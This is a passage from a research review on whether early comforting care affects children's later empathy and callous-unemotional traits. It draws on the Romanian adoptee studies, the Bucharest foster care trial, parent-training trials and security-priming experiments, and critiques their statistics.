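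Psychologists have studied children who were already in institutions, because it would be unethical to raise children there as an experiment. As a group, these children later have more callous-unemotional traits than other children. But many who spent a year or more in terrible conditions seem no more callous than average, at least after years in an adoptive family.

### What institutional care leaves out

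Institutions differ a lot in what they fail to provide. Van IJzendoorn, Palacios and Sonuga-Barke (2011) describe three levels of deprivation proposed by the psychologist Megan Gunnar. At the worst level, children lack adequate food and health care as well as stimulation and relationships. At the second, they are healthy and well fed but have little to do and no close relationships. At the third, their other needs are met, but they lack lasting relationships with caregivers.

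An institution of the third kind would be the best place to test whether personal care matters, because children there lack little else. But the most informative long-term study followed children from institutions of the worst kind, in Romania under the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu. *Early severe institutional deprivation is associated with a persistent variant*, one of the study's later papers, describes conditions there as ranging from poor to appalling. Edmund Sonuga-Barke, the psychologist who leads the study, told the British trade magazine Nursery World that some children spent most of the day chained in cots. They had no toys and little chance to become attached to an adult.

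### The English and Romanian adoptees

After Ceaușescu's government fell in 1989, families from abroad began adopting children from Romanian institutions. The English and Romanian Adoptees study enrolled 165 children whom British families had adopted from Romania. It also enrolled 52 children born in Britain who had not suffered early deprivation and were adopted before they were six months old.

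The Romanian children were between two weeks and 43 months old when they arrived, and 21 of them came from family homes, not institutions. *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems* reports that their deprivation lasted 12.5 months on average. Their new families were mostly stable and well off. Researchers assessed the children at ages 6, 11, 15 and 22 to 25.

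In many orphanages, the healthiest or most appealing children leave first, so those who stay longest may have been different from the start. *Do natural experiments have an important future* explains why this was much less of a problem in Romania. The children had entered the institutions very early in life, and almost none left before the government fell in 1989, so how long a child stayed depended mainly on her age at that time.

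*Child-to-adult neurodevelopmental and mental health trajectories after early life deprivation* (Sonuga-Barke, Kennedy and colleagues, 2017) found that children who had spent less than six months in an institution had about as few problems as the British adoptees. The risk rose sharply among those who had spent between 6 and 12 months there. Children who had spent more than six months there had more autistic symptoms, more trouble with attention and overactivity, and more undue friendliness towards strangers, and these differences lasted into adulthood.

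Other problems changed with age. Many of the most deprived children had an IQ below 80 at age six, but by adulthood this was no more common among them than among the other adoptees. Emotional problems were no more common in the most deprived group at six, but were three to four times as common by adulthood.

| | British adoptees | Romanian adoptees, under six months | Romanian adoptees, over six months |
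|---|---|---|---|
| Number at age six | 52 | 67 | 98 |
| Birth weight below 2.5 kg | 11.5% | 22.0% | 32.9% |
| Good relationship with adoptive parents, as adoptees rated it in early adulthood | 50.0% | 60.5% | 68.1% |
| Unemployed in early adulthood | 14.3% | 10.0% | 36.1% |
| Used mental health services between 15 and 23 | 9.5% | 22.9% | 43.1% |

The most deprived adoptees were at least as likely as the others to report a good relationship with their adoptive parents. The differences could be due to chance, but there is no sign that a year or more without a steady caregiver left most of them unable to become close to anyone.

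At every age, 15 of the most deprived adoptees (21%) had none of the problems that the researchers tracked. The researchers did not include callous-unemotional traits among these problems, so the figure doesn't measure how many adoptees developed ordinary concern for others.

### Friendliness to strangers

A child with disinhibited social engagement might climb onto a visitor's lap, ask a stranger very personal questions or walk off with someone she has just met. In early adulthood, 35% of the adoptees with more than six months of deprivation still behaved in this over-familiar way, compared with 6% of the British adoptees.

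The idea that institutions produce this behaviour is older than the Romanian study. Kay, Green and Sharma (2016), in *Disinhibited Attachment Disorder in UK Adopted Children During Middle Childhood*, trace it to research on children in British orphanages, where staff were supposed to avoid close ties with individual children. Some of the children were friendly to everyone and clung to adults, while others were withdrawn and unresponsive.

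The friendly children seem very unlike the cold, "affectionless" young people Bowlby described. In an institution, a child who smiles at all the staff may get more attention than one who waits for a favourite. But children can want company without feeling concern for others. A child who hugs a stranger, for example, may have no interest in how the stranger feels.

Over-friendly children can still form attachments. At age six, 53% of the over-friendly adoptees were securely attached, compared with 79% of the others. As adults, the two groups rated their attachment to their parents about equally.

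### Callous-unemotional traits at 15 and in adulthood

When the adoptees were about 15, they and their parents completed the Inventory of Callous-Unemotional Traits, which is scored from 0 to 72. *Adolescent callous–unemotional traits and conduct disorder in adoptees* (Kumsta, Sonuga-Barke and Rutter, 2012) reports that the parents' ratings averaged 26.1 and the adolescents' self-ratings averaged 20.4. Other researchers have suggested that scores above 21 from parents, or above 24 from adolescents, indicate raised traits, so only the parents' average was in the raised range.

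Kumsta and colleagues classed the top fifth of scores as "high", whatever those scores were, so their figures can't show how common callousness was. Among the other four fifths, the average parent rating was 21.0, very close to the suggested cut-off. If those scores were spread evenly around their average, about two fifths of the whole sample scored below the cut-off. However, the sample included adoptees with little deprivation, so the share below the cut-off could be lower among the most deprived.

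Of 22 adolescents whose parents rated them as highly callous, 19 did not have conduct disorder, a diagnosis for persistent aggression or rule-breaking. Kumsta and colleagues suggest that good adoptive homes may have kept the callousness from leading to bad behaviour, or that callousness after deprivation may have different causes from the kind psychologists usually study.

The adult follow-up shows more clearly how many deprived children turned out much like other people. Parents rated the traits again when the adoptees were in their early twenties. Adoptees with little or no deprivation averaged 19.6. Of the 72 with more than six months of deprivation, the 51 who were not over-friendly with strangers averaged 21.4, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The 21 who were over-friendly averaged 32.8.

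So about seven in ten of the most deprived adults belonged to a group whose average was close to normal. Some individuals in that group must have scored well above the average, and some parents didn't return the questionnaire. The overall average for the most deprived adults is also uncertain. These figures imply about 25, but Pasalich, Aquilina and colleagues (2023), in *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality*, estimated 29.4 from another analysis of the same cohort.

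Still, this is evidence against the idea that a child who misses responsive care in her first year can never develop ordinary concern. It doesn't refute the strong care claim, because all these children later had parents, and the care they received from age one, two or three could have been enough. The adoptees who turned out well don't support the needs claim either, because they had both needs and care, though the care came later than it does for most children.

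The high scores of the over-friendly group are also hard to interpret. These adults had many more symptoms of attention problems and autism, and the questionnaire includes items on effort at schoolwork and showing emotion. A distractible student who rarely shows feelings could get a high score and still be upset when a friend is hurt.

A small clinical study suggests that callousness may be more closely linked to not seeking or responding to comfort than to over-friendliness. Pasalich and colleagues describe 20 children with attachment problems who had been in various kinds of care. Fifteen were over-friendly and also failed to seek or respond to comfort, and all 15 had marked callous-unemotional traits. The other five were only over-friendly, and none had marked callous-unemotional traits. This fits the idea that comfort matters, though a child who is already callous may also be less interested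 in being comforted.

### Time in care

If lack of care produces callousness, children who went without care for longer should be more callous. Pasalich and colleagues reviewed 22 studies of people who had lived in institutions, in small group homes, in foster families or with relatives. On average, these people had higher levels of callous-unemotional or psychopathic traits than the general population. Five of the studies compared young people's scores with the suggested cut-offs. In two of those five, the average score was below the cut-off but still well above the community average.

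Only two studies tested whether the traits increased with time in care, and neither found a significant link. One was Kumsta and colleagues' study of the Romanian adoptees. The other, from Spain, found higher levels of the traits in foster children than in other children, but no significant link with how long they had been fostered.

The Romanian result is weak evidence that the length of time in institutions doesn't matter. Adolescents in the top fifth and the rest differed in time spent in institutions, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 8% of the time. This doesn't meet the usual 5% standard, but a study with so few high scorers could easily miss a real link. Extra time might also add little if most of the harm occurs once deprivation has lasted between 6 and 12 months.

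A longer stay in foster care could mean more care rather than less, because a foster child has at least one adult whose job is to look after her, while a child in an orphanage may have nobody to comfort her. Half the studies in the review were of children living with foster parents or relatives, and only 23% were of children in institutions. Five of the 22 studies used the same Romanian adoptees, so the evidence on institutions comes from fewer children than the number of studies suggests.

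### How the children treat other people

Most of this research relies on questionnaires about callousness, which are a poor substitute for watching a child when someone is hurt. In *Friendship and social functioning following early institutional rearing*, Humphreys, Gabard-Durnam and colleagues (2018) came closer to this by examining specific behaviors with peers. They compared 67 children who had once lived in institutions with 75 raised by their biological families, all aged 7 to 13.

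The two groups did not differ in empathic concern or in how readily they approached other children. However, more than a quarter of the children who had lived in institutions scored above the cut-off for social problems, and as a group they did worse on a computer task that involved learning from social cues. Symptoms of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder accounted statistically for these difficulties. Children with such symptoms may interrupt games and miss other children's signals, and so lose friends even if they care about them.

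This is some of the most direct evidence that children who start life in an institution can still develop empathic concern. But with groups of this size, a real difference of a third of a standard deviation would go undetected about half the time. These children had also left their institutions, so the study doesn't show what happens to children who stay.

*Role of Institutionalization in Interoception, Emotion Regulation, and Prosocial Behavior* (Cuadros, Escobar-Falla and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 children aged four to six who were still living in a temporary home in Cali, Colombia, with 25 who had always lived with their biological families. The study tested whether the two groups differed in cooperation and in sensing their own bodies. According to the theory of co-regulation, children learn to interpret bodily signals through an adult's care.

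To test how well the children sensed their hearts, the researchers had them do jumping jacks and then say how fast their hearts were beating. The children answered by choosing a turtle for very slow, a penguin for slow, a cat for fast or a jaguar for very fast, while a chest monitor recorded their actual heart rate. Both groups were close to right on average, though the children in the home tended to underestimate their heart rate and the others tended to overestimate it.

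In a second test, cartoon characters moved in or out of time with the child's heartbeat while a camera tracked where the child looked. Neither group seemed to tell the two apart. Together, the tests give little support to the idea that children without steady care are worse at sensing their bodies' signals, since guessing slightly low is not obviously worse than guessing slightly high.

The groups differed more clearly in cooperation, with the children who lived with their families cooperating more. Each child had three minutes to catch rubber animals with an experimenter, using fishing rods joined together so that both had to coordinate. The groups did not differ in whether they would wait for three stickers instead of taking one immediately, so poor self-control is unlikely to explain the difference in cooperation.

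However, a child can cooperate because the game is fun, and nobody in the game needs comfort. A child who has recently lost her home may also be wary of an unfamiliar adult. The children in Cali were in temporary care during proceedings to protect their rights, so many may have lived with their families for years and been neglected or abused there. Cuadros and colleagues' results therefore can't isolate the effect of living in an institution, let alone of growing up in one from infancy.

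### Adversity and greater empathy

In *Early adversity predicts adoptees' enduring emotional and behavioral problems in childhood*, Paine, Fahey and colleagues (2020) followed 96 children in Wales for four years after they joined adoptive families. Adoptive parents rated children who had spent longer in care beforehand as slightly more prosocial, by roughly a third of a point on a ten-point scale for each extra year.

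The link appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the children; the unadjusted correlation was .02. In Wales, "care" usually meant a foster family, often after neglect or abuse at home. Paine and colleagues suggest that the children may have benefited from moving to a safe home with a sensitive carer. If so, their result supports the weak care claim, which it at first seems to contradict.

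Research on early adversity in general is just as divided, according to a review of 43 studies cited by Speidel and colleagues. The findings may differ partly because researchers measured different things. *Elevated empathy in adults following childhood trauma* (Greenberg, Baron-Cohen and colleagues, 2018) found that adults who reported a traumatic event in childhood rated themselves as more empathic. *Adverse Childhood Experiences* (Cerqueira and Almeida, 2023) found the opposite in 92 adults who reported on a range of childhood hardships.

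Personal distress may explain some of the increases, since many empathy scales include it. *Increased empathic distress in adults* (Benz, Dimitroff and colleagues, 2023), a study of 228 adults, found that those who reported more maltreatment as children became more distressed by other people's suffering.

Adults who grew up in Irish institutions have also described being especially sensitive to other people's pain. *Childhood adversity and later life prosocial behavior*, an interview study, reports that they often sympathized with fellow survivors, whom they felt uniquely able to help. Suffering may therefore influence whom people feel for as well as how much they feel. The interviews can't show whether these adults felt more concern than other people do, or whether someone had cared for them before or after they entered an institution.

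### Separating missing care from other harm

The Romanian children lacked much more than a steady caregiver, and hunger alone could have affected their brains and so their behaviour. A brain-scanning study of 67 of the adoptees gives some evidence against this. According to the NIHR Maudsley BRC (2020), a research centre in London, neither nutrition, physical growth nor a genetic tendency towards smaller brains explained the changes in brain structure linked to deprivation. But the researchers did not measure empathic concern, so hunger could still have contributed to callousness.

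Harm before birth is another possibility. Mothers who gave up their babies may have been poorer, more stressed or more likely to smoke in pregnancy, and Sonuga-Barke and colleagues had little information about this. A third of the children with more than six months of deprivation had a low birth weight, compared with 22% of those with less. That difference could be due to chance, and adjusting for birth weight didn't change the main results. The two groups were similar in the few genes the researchers checked. However, the team made these checks for the problems they tracked into adulthood, not for callous-unemotional traits.

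Neglect and abuse may also have different effects. In their review, Pasalich and colleagues report that young Canadian women who had been in foster care were more likely to have strong psychopathic traits if their fathers were abusive. Surprisingly, parental neglect predicted weaker traits. This is evidence against treating all bad care as a single cause. If staff or older children hit the Romanian orphans, violence could have caused some of the effects that seem to come from a lack of comfort.

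Selection could make institutional care look less harmful than it was. British couples may have chosen the babies who looked healthiest or smiled most. By some estimates, infections also killed 40% of the children in these institutions each winter, so the survivors may have been unusually resilient.

Children who spent three years in an institution were there at ages two and three as well as in infancy. At every later assessment, they had also spent less time with their new parents than children who left earlier. If they seem less concerned about others at 15, the reason could be the longer deprivation, the ages at which it happened or the shorter time in a family.

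Statistical adjustment can't fully separate these influences. Randomly assigning institutionalised children to foster care, as researchers did in Bucharest, allows a better comparison, because the children who move and those who stay should have had similar prenatal conditions, food and treatment up to that point.

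## Randomised trials that improve a child's care

In Bucharest, researchers drew slips of paper from a hat to decide which of 136 children in institutions would move to foster families. At age 12, the two groups had similar average levels of callous-unemotional traits, though very high levels seemed rarer among the children assigned to foster care. A few other trials have tested whether training parents reduces these traits, with mixed results.

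### The Bucharest Early Intervention Project

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project began in 2001 and remains the only randomised trial of foster care as an alternative to institutions. *A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* (2023) reports that researchers screened 187 children in six institutions and excluded 51 with serious medical conditions. The other 136 were between 6 and 31 months old, and their parents had abandoned them at birth or soon after. The researchers randomly assigned 68 to foster care and 68 to "care as usual", keeping siblings together. At the start, the two groups were similar in IQ, growth and the share of their lives spent in institutions.

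Bucharest had very few foster families, so the researchers worked with Romanian officials to recruit 56. The children moved in at an average age of about 23 months, ranging from under 7 months to 33 months. Social workers helped the foster parents understand how life in an institution might affect a child's behaviour, and encouraged them to commit emotionally to the child. Wade, Zeanah and colleagues (2019), in *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment*, describe the aim as making caregivers more available, sensitive, stimulating and affectionate. Children who moved therefore gained much more than comfort, so comparing the two groups can't show which part of family life made a difference.

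The researchers also recruited 72 children of similar ages from Bucharest paediatric clinics, according to *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression*. None of these children had lived in an institution. They show how typical children in the city develop, but they were not randomly assigned to their families. In Wade and colleagues' sample at age 12, about 95% of the clinic children were ethnically Romanian, compared with just over half of the children from institutions, many of whom were Roma. Differences between the two groups could therefore reflect poverty or discrimination as well as care.

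### Why half the children stayed in institutions

Earlier research had suggested that children do better in families, so leaving half of the 136 children in institutions needs a justification. One is that very few of the 136 would have had a foster family without the project, and a lottery is a fair way to share out scarce places. A critic could reply that researchers who recruited 56 families might have recruited more.

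The project did not keep any child in an institution for the research. After the draw, Romanian child protection authorities decided where every child lived, and they could move a child from the care-as-usual group to a family. The lead researchers' universities and the local child protection commissions approved the study. When the children were four and a half, the Romanian government took over support for the foster families.

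Most of the care-as-usual children stayed in institutions until at least age five. By about age 12, children in the trial had spent between 4% and 100% of their lives in institutions. By 18, all but 13 of the care-as-usual children had moved to a family. At the last follow-up, between ages 16 and 18, 37 of the 65 children in the foster care group whom the researchers could follow no longer lived with their first foster family.

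The researchers used an intent-to-treat analysis, which compares the children by their original random assignment, wherever they lived later. This keeps the comparison fair, because the children whom the authorities chose to move may have been healthier or easier to place. It also tends to make the effect of family care look smaller, since most children in both groups eventually received some.

The trial can test the weak care claim but not the strong one, because the care-as-usual children also had caregivers and most of these children later had families.

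### Callous-unemotional traits at age 12

In *High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits following Early Deprivation in Boys*, Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues (2015) studied 95 of the 136 children at an average age of 12 years and 9 months, along with 50 of the children who had never lived in an institution. The children from institutions had more callous-unemotional traits than the comparison children. According to Pasalich and colleagues, the average parent rating for the children from institutions was above the suggested cut-off for raised traits.

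However, children randomly assigned to foster care and those assigned to care as usual did not differ significantly in their overall callousness scores. This comparison is the simplest test of whether the better care reduced callousness.

Despite the null result, foster care could have made the children somewhat less callous on average. With 95 children in two groups, a study would miss a true difference of a third of a standard deviation about two times in three.

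### How many children scored very high

Humphreys and colleagues also counted the children whose scores were more than two standard deviations above the sample's average. Pasalich and colleagues report that children in care as usual were 7.20 times more likely to score above this cut-off. They don't give the number of children or say whether the figure compares risks (the share of each group above the cut-off) or odds (the number above it divided by the number below it).

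If the figure is unadjusted and the two groups were of similar size, very few sets of whole-number counts produce exactly 7.20. The table below shows the best-fitting counts, treating 7.20 as an odds ratio. These counts are reconstructed, not published.

| Assigned to | Above the cut-off | Below the cut-off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care as usual | 6 | 40 | 46 |
| Foster care | 1 | 48 | 49 |

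The odds of scoring above the cut-off are 6 to 40 in care as usual and 1 to 48 in foster care, an odds ratio of 7.20. The risks are 13% and 2%, so with these numbers children in care as usual would be about 6.4 times as likely to score above the cut-off.

The figure of 7.20 is probably an odds ratio. If it were a risk ratio, the best fit would be 8 of 50 children in care as usual and 1 of 45 in foster care. But Wade and colleagues had data at age 12 for 48 children in care as usual and 50 in foster care, which is closer to the group sizes in the table.

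On either reading, the result probably depends on fewer than ten children, only one of them in the foster care group. If one more foster child had scored above the cut-off, the odds ratio would have fallen from 7.20 to about 3.5. Given the numbers in the table, the true odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 down to 0.8, which would mean slightly more callousness in foster care.

Foster care might still protect a few vulnerable children from becoming very callous while doing little for the rest. That would explain why the groups differed in very high scores but not on average. But a cut-off discards information, because it treats a child just below it the same as one with no callous traits. Researchers can also choose from several cut-offs, and each is another opportunity for a difference to appear by chance.

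Another result makes the cut-off finding harder to trust. Children who had started life in institutions had higher average scores than the comparison children, but Pasalich and colleagues report that they were not significantly more likely to score above the cut-off. Assignment to foster care showed the opposite pattern, since it was linked to whether children scored above the cut-off but not to their average score. Such a mismatch can easily arise by chance in groups this small.

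### The result in boys

The effect of foster care was stronger in boys. Boys assigned to foster care had significantly fewer callous-unemotional traits than boys assigned to care as usual. The difference across all the children was not significant, so girls probably benefited little or not at all.

Random assignment makes the comparison between boys fair, but the estimate is imprecise because there are so few of them. Wade and colleagues' sample at the same age included 27 boys from care as usual and 24 from foster care. With about that many boys, a difference would have to exceed roughly half a standard deviation to be statistically significant. If the true benefit is smaller than that, any significant result must overestimate it.

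Testing boys and girls separately also makes a false positive more likely. If foster care had no effect on anyone, two separate tests at the usual 5% threshold would still produce at least one significant result about 10% of the time.

The difference between the sexes may be real, because boys tend to have more callous-unemotional traits and so have more room to improve. But the 2023 analysis, which pooled the trial's data on five kinds of psychological problem, found no sign that foster care helped boys more than girls overall. Because the five did not include callous-unemotional traits, this finding makes the result in boys less likely to be real but does not contradict it.

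### Comfort, warmth and mediation analysis

Humphreys and colleagues found that caregivers' responsiveness to distress statistically explained the effect of foster care on boys' callous-unemotional traits, while caregivers' warmth did not. According to NEJM Journal Watch, researchers had assessed both by filming the children with their caregivers at 30 and 42 months.

They reached this conclusion through mediation analysis, which tests whether a treatment has its effect through a change in something else. To use invented numbers, suppose foster care makes caregivers 0.8 standard deviations more responsive and, among boys with the same assignment, each extra standard deviation of responsiveness goes with traits that are 0.5 standard deviations lower. Multiplying the two gives a reduction of 0.4 standard deviations through responsiveness. If foster care lowered the boys' traits by 0.5 in total,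 something else would account for the remaining 0.1.

Only the first number in that example comes from a fair comparison. Chance decided which boys went to foster families, but nobody randomly assigned caregivers to be more or less responsive within each group. A toddler who rarely looks to adults when he is upset gives his caregiver little to respond to, and he may also be more callous at 12 whatever the caregiver does. His callousness would then look like a result of unresponsive care even though the care did not cause it.

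Some of the apparent effect of responsiveness may also come from other features of foster care, unless the researchers measured and adjusted for them. At 42 months, most of the care-as-usual children were still in institutions, so caregivers who responded well to distress were more often foster parents. Children in foster care also had more conversation, more play and the same people around them every day.

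The null result for warmth is even weaker evidence that warmth does not matter. With only about 50 boys, one measure can easily reach statistical significance while another just misses it, even when their effects are nearly the same. To show that comfort matters more than warmth, the researchers would need to test the difference between the two effects directly.

Still, the Bucharest finding agrees with *Untangling the links of parental responsiveness to distress and warmth*, in which mothers' comforting, but not their warmth, predicted schoolchildren's empathy. Wright and colleagues, however, found that warmth mattered too. The Bucharest result makes it more plausible that comfort has an effect, but it doesn't prove experimentally that comfort was the cause.

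*Don't want to raise a psychopath?*, Tulane University's press release about the study, presented it as the first to show that an intervention could prevent the precursors to psychopathy, and said that sensitive caregiving had made boys more empathic. It did not mention that the two randomised groups had similar average scores. A child with raised callous-unemotional traits at 12 will also not necessarily become a psychopathic adult.

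### What foster care changed most

The 2023 analysis combined 7,088 scores from 130 of the children, collected between the ages of 30 months and 18 years. The table shows how far the foster care group differed from the care-as-usual group, in standard deviations. Positive numbers favour foster care for IQ, growth and brain activity, while negative numbers favour it for psychological problems.

| Outcome | Difference | Plausible range |
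|---|---|---|
| Not seeking or responding to comfort (reactive attachment disorder) | −.61 | −.81 to −.39 |
| IQ | .39 | .16 to .63 |
| Over-friendliness with strangers | −.35 | −.56 to −.15 |
| Physical growth | .28 | .07 to .48 |
| Anxiety, low mood and similar problems | −.22 | −.42 to −.03 |
| Aggression and rule-breaking | −.15 | −.32 to .05 |
| Attention problems and overactivity | −.05 | −.24 to .15 |
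| Brain electrical activity (alpha waves) | .06 | −.16 to .29 |

None of these outcomes measures concern for others. Aggression comes closest, but a child can be aggressive because she is frightened or impulsive and still feel sorry afterwards. The benefit for aggression and rule-breaking was close to zero in early childhood and became significant only in adolescence.

The largest benefit was in seeking and accepting comfort. The average level of callous-unemotional traits did not clearly fall, although attachment theorists would expect children who become better at seeking and accepting comfort to show more empathic concern.

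That may be because the expected effect is very small. In studies of children and teenagers, attachment security correlated at only .16 with affective empathy. If comfort-seeking correlates with empathy about as strongly, and does so entirely because it increases empathy, then improving it by .61 standard deviations would raise empathy by only about a tenth of a standard deviation (.61 × .16). A trial would need more than 3,000 children to detect an effect that small reliably, so the Bucharest trial could easily have missed it even if attachment theory is right.

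Many of the scores came from adults who knew the children, and *A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* cautions that foster parents may rate their children more favourably than other informants do. The same bias could affect parents' ratings of callous-unemotional traits. It can't explain the gains in IQ or growth, because those measures don't rely on adults' ratings.

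Children in foster care also seemed to cope better with later hardship. Wade and colleagues counted stressful events, such as a death in the family, in the children's lives at age 12. In the care-as-usual group, children who had been through more of these events were more aggressive and broke more rules at 16, with an effect of .30, compared with .04 in the foster care group.

This fits the theory that early comfort helps children regulate distress. But the plausible ranges for the two groups overlapped, so the difference between them is less certain than it looks. Wade and colleagues also measured only how the children behaved under stress, not whether they cared about other people's stress.

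### Life skills at 18

*Severe early deprivation leaves lasting mark on life skills 16 years later* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on Megan Hare and colleagues' newer study from the project. It covered 93 of the 136 children, by then almost 19 on average. The study tested "adaptive functioning", the practical skills people need to live independently, such as looking after themselves, communicating and getting on with others.

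The foster care group functioned at the level of a typical person aged 15.2 years, and the care-as-usual group at the level of one aged 12.5 years. Both groups were well behind young people who had never lived in an institution. The gap between the randomised groups was clearest in communication and social skills.

The study shows that placing a child in a family before age three can affect how she gets on with other people 16 years later, although by then most of the other group had also lived in families. This is a finding about social skill, which is not the same as concern.

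Hare and colleagues found that the quality of care at ages 12 and 16 statistically explained the benefit. Two project staff members who knew the family rated that care. Teenagers with better social skills may be easier to look after well, so their skills could partly explain the quality of care they received.

### Training parents

Foster care changes almost everything in a child's life at once, whereas programmes that train parents leave the child with the same people in the same home. In Attachment and Biobehavioral Catch-up, for example, a coach visits the home and comments as the parent responds to the child. Circle of Security teaches parents to recognise when a child wants comfort and when she wants to explore. In video-feedback programmes, parents watch films of themselves with their child.

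If researchers randomly assign parents to a programme meant to improve their care and the children later show more concern, genes can't explain the difference. To support the weak care claim, researchers have to test how the child responds when someone else is hurt, or at least measure her empathy or callous-unemotional traits. Showing that the parent became more sensitive or the child more securely attached is not enough.

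Some trials that measured callous-unemotional traits involved children who already had behaviour problems. In Israel, researchers assigned the parents of 209 preschoolers with such problems either to a 14-session course called Hitkashrut or to minimal help. The children's callous-unemotional traits decreased after the course. This is some of the better evidence that changing how parents behave can reduce these traits. However, parents know whether they took the course, and if they also rate their children, those who attended 14 sessions may be more inclined to see an improvement.

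Ordinary parent training often fails to bring the behaviour of children with marked callous-unemotional traits into the normal range. Fleming, Neo and colleagues (2022), in *Parent Training Adapted to the Needs of Children With Callous–Unemotional Traits*, therefore ran a randomised trial of a version adapted to these children's difficulties. The adapted training was based on parent-child interaction therapy, in which a therapist coaches parents while they play with their child.

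The adapted therapy has shown promise for children with primary traits, who are callous but not anxious. But in one group that received it, affective empathy did not improve in children with either primary or secondary traits. If that result is replicated, parents can learn to manage a callous child's behaviour even if she does not come to feel more for other people. The result would also count against the idea that secondary traits, which psychologists often attribute to mistreatment, go away once a child's care improves. However, a short course of therapy may be too little to make up for years of bad treatment.

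Results in teenagers are also weak. Multisystemic therapy is an intensive treatment in which therapists work with the families of seriously antisocial teenagers. In one trial, callous-unemotional traits fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation in the teenagers who received it, but this change could have been due to chance.

Another approach is to teach concern to the young people themselves. Pasalich and colleagues describe a trial by Reddy and others in which teenagers in foster care, aged 14.7 on average, took a six-week group course in compassion that included mindfulness exercises. Afterwards they rated themselves no lower on callous-unemotional traits than teenagers still on the waiting list. The course did not change how anyone cared for them, so we can learn little about the effects of care from the result. The researchers also lost the parents' ratings through a data collection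 error, leaving only the teenagers' own ratings of how much they cared about others.

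## Laboratory experiments on adults and animals

Laboratory experiments are quicker and easier to control than trials of foster care or parent training. Psychologists can make adults feel more secure for a few minutes and then show them someone in distress. Biologists can choose which mother raises a rat from the day it is born, or raise a monkey without a mother.

Some of these experiments measure how an animal cares for its own young. Others measure whether a person or animal helps strangers, or which strangers they choose to help. A rat that often licks her pups might still ignore a trapped rat she doesn't know, so good mothering is only weak evidence of wider concern.

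### Reminding adults of someone who comforts them

In security priming, researchers briefly remind adults of someone who comforts them, then measure how they respond to another person. Shaver, Mikulincer and Cassidy argue in *Attachment and prosocial behavior* that people who feel safe should find it easier to attend to others.

*Attachment, caregiving, and altruism* (Mikulincer, Shaver and colleagues, 2005) reports five experiments that tested this idea with participants in Israel and the United States. *An attachment theoretical approach to compassion and altruism* (Gillath, Shaver and Mikulincer, 2005) describes the procedure behind the best-known results. A student believed she was watching another student take part in a stress study over a video link, but the other student was an actor on tape. The actor seemed increasingly upset by a series of unpleasant tasks, until she was due to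 pet a large live tarantula. After a break, the experimenter said that the woman refused to go on but was willing to swap places with the participant.

Just before the video, the researchers had randomly assigned each participant to be reminded of someone who gave her a sense of security, someone close who did not, or an acquaintance. They either flashed the person's name on a screen too quickly for her to notice or asked her to recall a time with that person.

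Students reminded of someone who made them feel secure reported more compassion and less personal distress, and were more willing to take the woman's place. Both kinds of reminder had this effect. Thinking of someone close did not have it unless that person also made them feel secure, which suggests that comfort mattered more than familiarity. Whatever the reminder, students who were generally avoidant in relationships felt less compassion and were less willing to help. Anxious students felt more distress but were no less willing to help.

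People sometimes help others to cheer themselves up, so two more experiments tested whether security increased only that motive. Students read a newspaper article about a woman in severe personal and financial trouble. In one experiment, half of them expected to watch something like a comedy film afterwards, which would improve their mood whether or not they helped. In the other, half learned that the woman was chronically depressed and that help might not make her happier.

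Mikulincer and Shaver (2007), in *Boosting Attachment Security to Promote Mental Health, Prosocial Values, and Inter-Group Tolerance*, report that both changes made students less compassionate and less willing to help after a neutral reminder, but not after a reminder of security. Students reminded of security seemed to care about the woman herself, not only about how helping would make them feel.

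A good mood doesn't seem to explain the effect either. In an earlier experiment, Mikulincer and other colleagues asked people to read about a student whose parents had died in a car crash. Participants felt more compassion if they had first read a story about a loving person giving support. Something that only cheered them up made them less distressed by the student's loss but no more compassionate.

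### How reliable the priming results are

According to *Epidemiology of compassion*, a literature review, security priming increased both compassion and helping in all five of the 2005 experiments. Even if each experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, all five would succeed only about a third of the time. The researchers may have been lucky, or the effect may be large, but five successes out of five can also happen when disappointing results go unpublished.

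A later pair of experiments, by a team that included some of the same researchers, had less consistent results. Cassidy, Stern and colleagues (2018), in *Influences on Care for Others*, asked 153 American students to recall either a time when someone close had hurt their feelings or what they had eaten the day before. The students then spent two minutes picturing either the person they could most depend on for comfort or a classmate they hardly knew. Finally, they read about Lisa, a middle-aged woman who had lost her job and was sleeping on the street.

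Picturing a comforting person increased students' empathy for Lisa by about 0.4 standard deviations overall, but only those who had recalled being hurt seemed to benefit. Recalling being hurt lowered empathy by about half a point on a seven-point scale in students who did not picture a comforting person, but did not detectably lower it in those who did.

In the second experiment, with 154 new students, Lisa was a young woman whose boyfriend had cheated on her and thrown her out. This time, picturing a comforting person made no clear difference to empathy overall, though it seemed to increase empathy in students who were anxious about their relationships. Recalling being hurt now seemed to increase empathy slightly, but the effect just missed statistical significance.

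These results are relevant to the needs claim because remembering one's own hurt reduced empathy for an older homeless woman and perhaps increased it for someone with a similar problem. Vulnerability may help people sympathise with those who resemble them while making them more guarded with others. But the two stories differed in several ways besides Lisa's age, and the students only answered questionnaires. The empathy score also combined sympathy with willingness to help, views about who was to blame, and low personal distress, so it did not measure concern alone.

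Gillath, Liese and Karantzas (2025), in *Can a One-Time Subtle Attachment Security Priming Impact Outcomes*, tried priming outside the laboratory. They put up a poster of either a Picasso drawing of a mother embracing her baby or an abstract design near the entrance to busy university buildings. Inside, an assistant asked passers-by to take part in an unpaid study. Of the 21,319 passers-by counted, 82 agreed, 44 after the mother-and-baby poster and 38 after the abstract one.

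Those two numbers are close, yet Gillath and colleagues report a statistically significant difference, which would require that many fewer people passed the mother-and-baby poster. The published test result implies that roughly 8,800 people passed it, compared with 12,500 for the other poster, so about 5 people per 1,000 volunteered instead of 3. But an assistant can approach a larger share of passersby when there are fewer of them, which could produce the same difference. Filling in a survey is also very different from responding to someone in distress.

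A meta-analysis of 120 security-priming studies, with 18,949 participants, found an average effect of .44 standard deviations on behaviour. If that figure is right, a typical person reminded of security would score higher than about two thirds of those who were not. However, the studies covered many kinds of behaviour besides helping, and checks for missing negative results gave a mixed picture.

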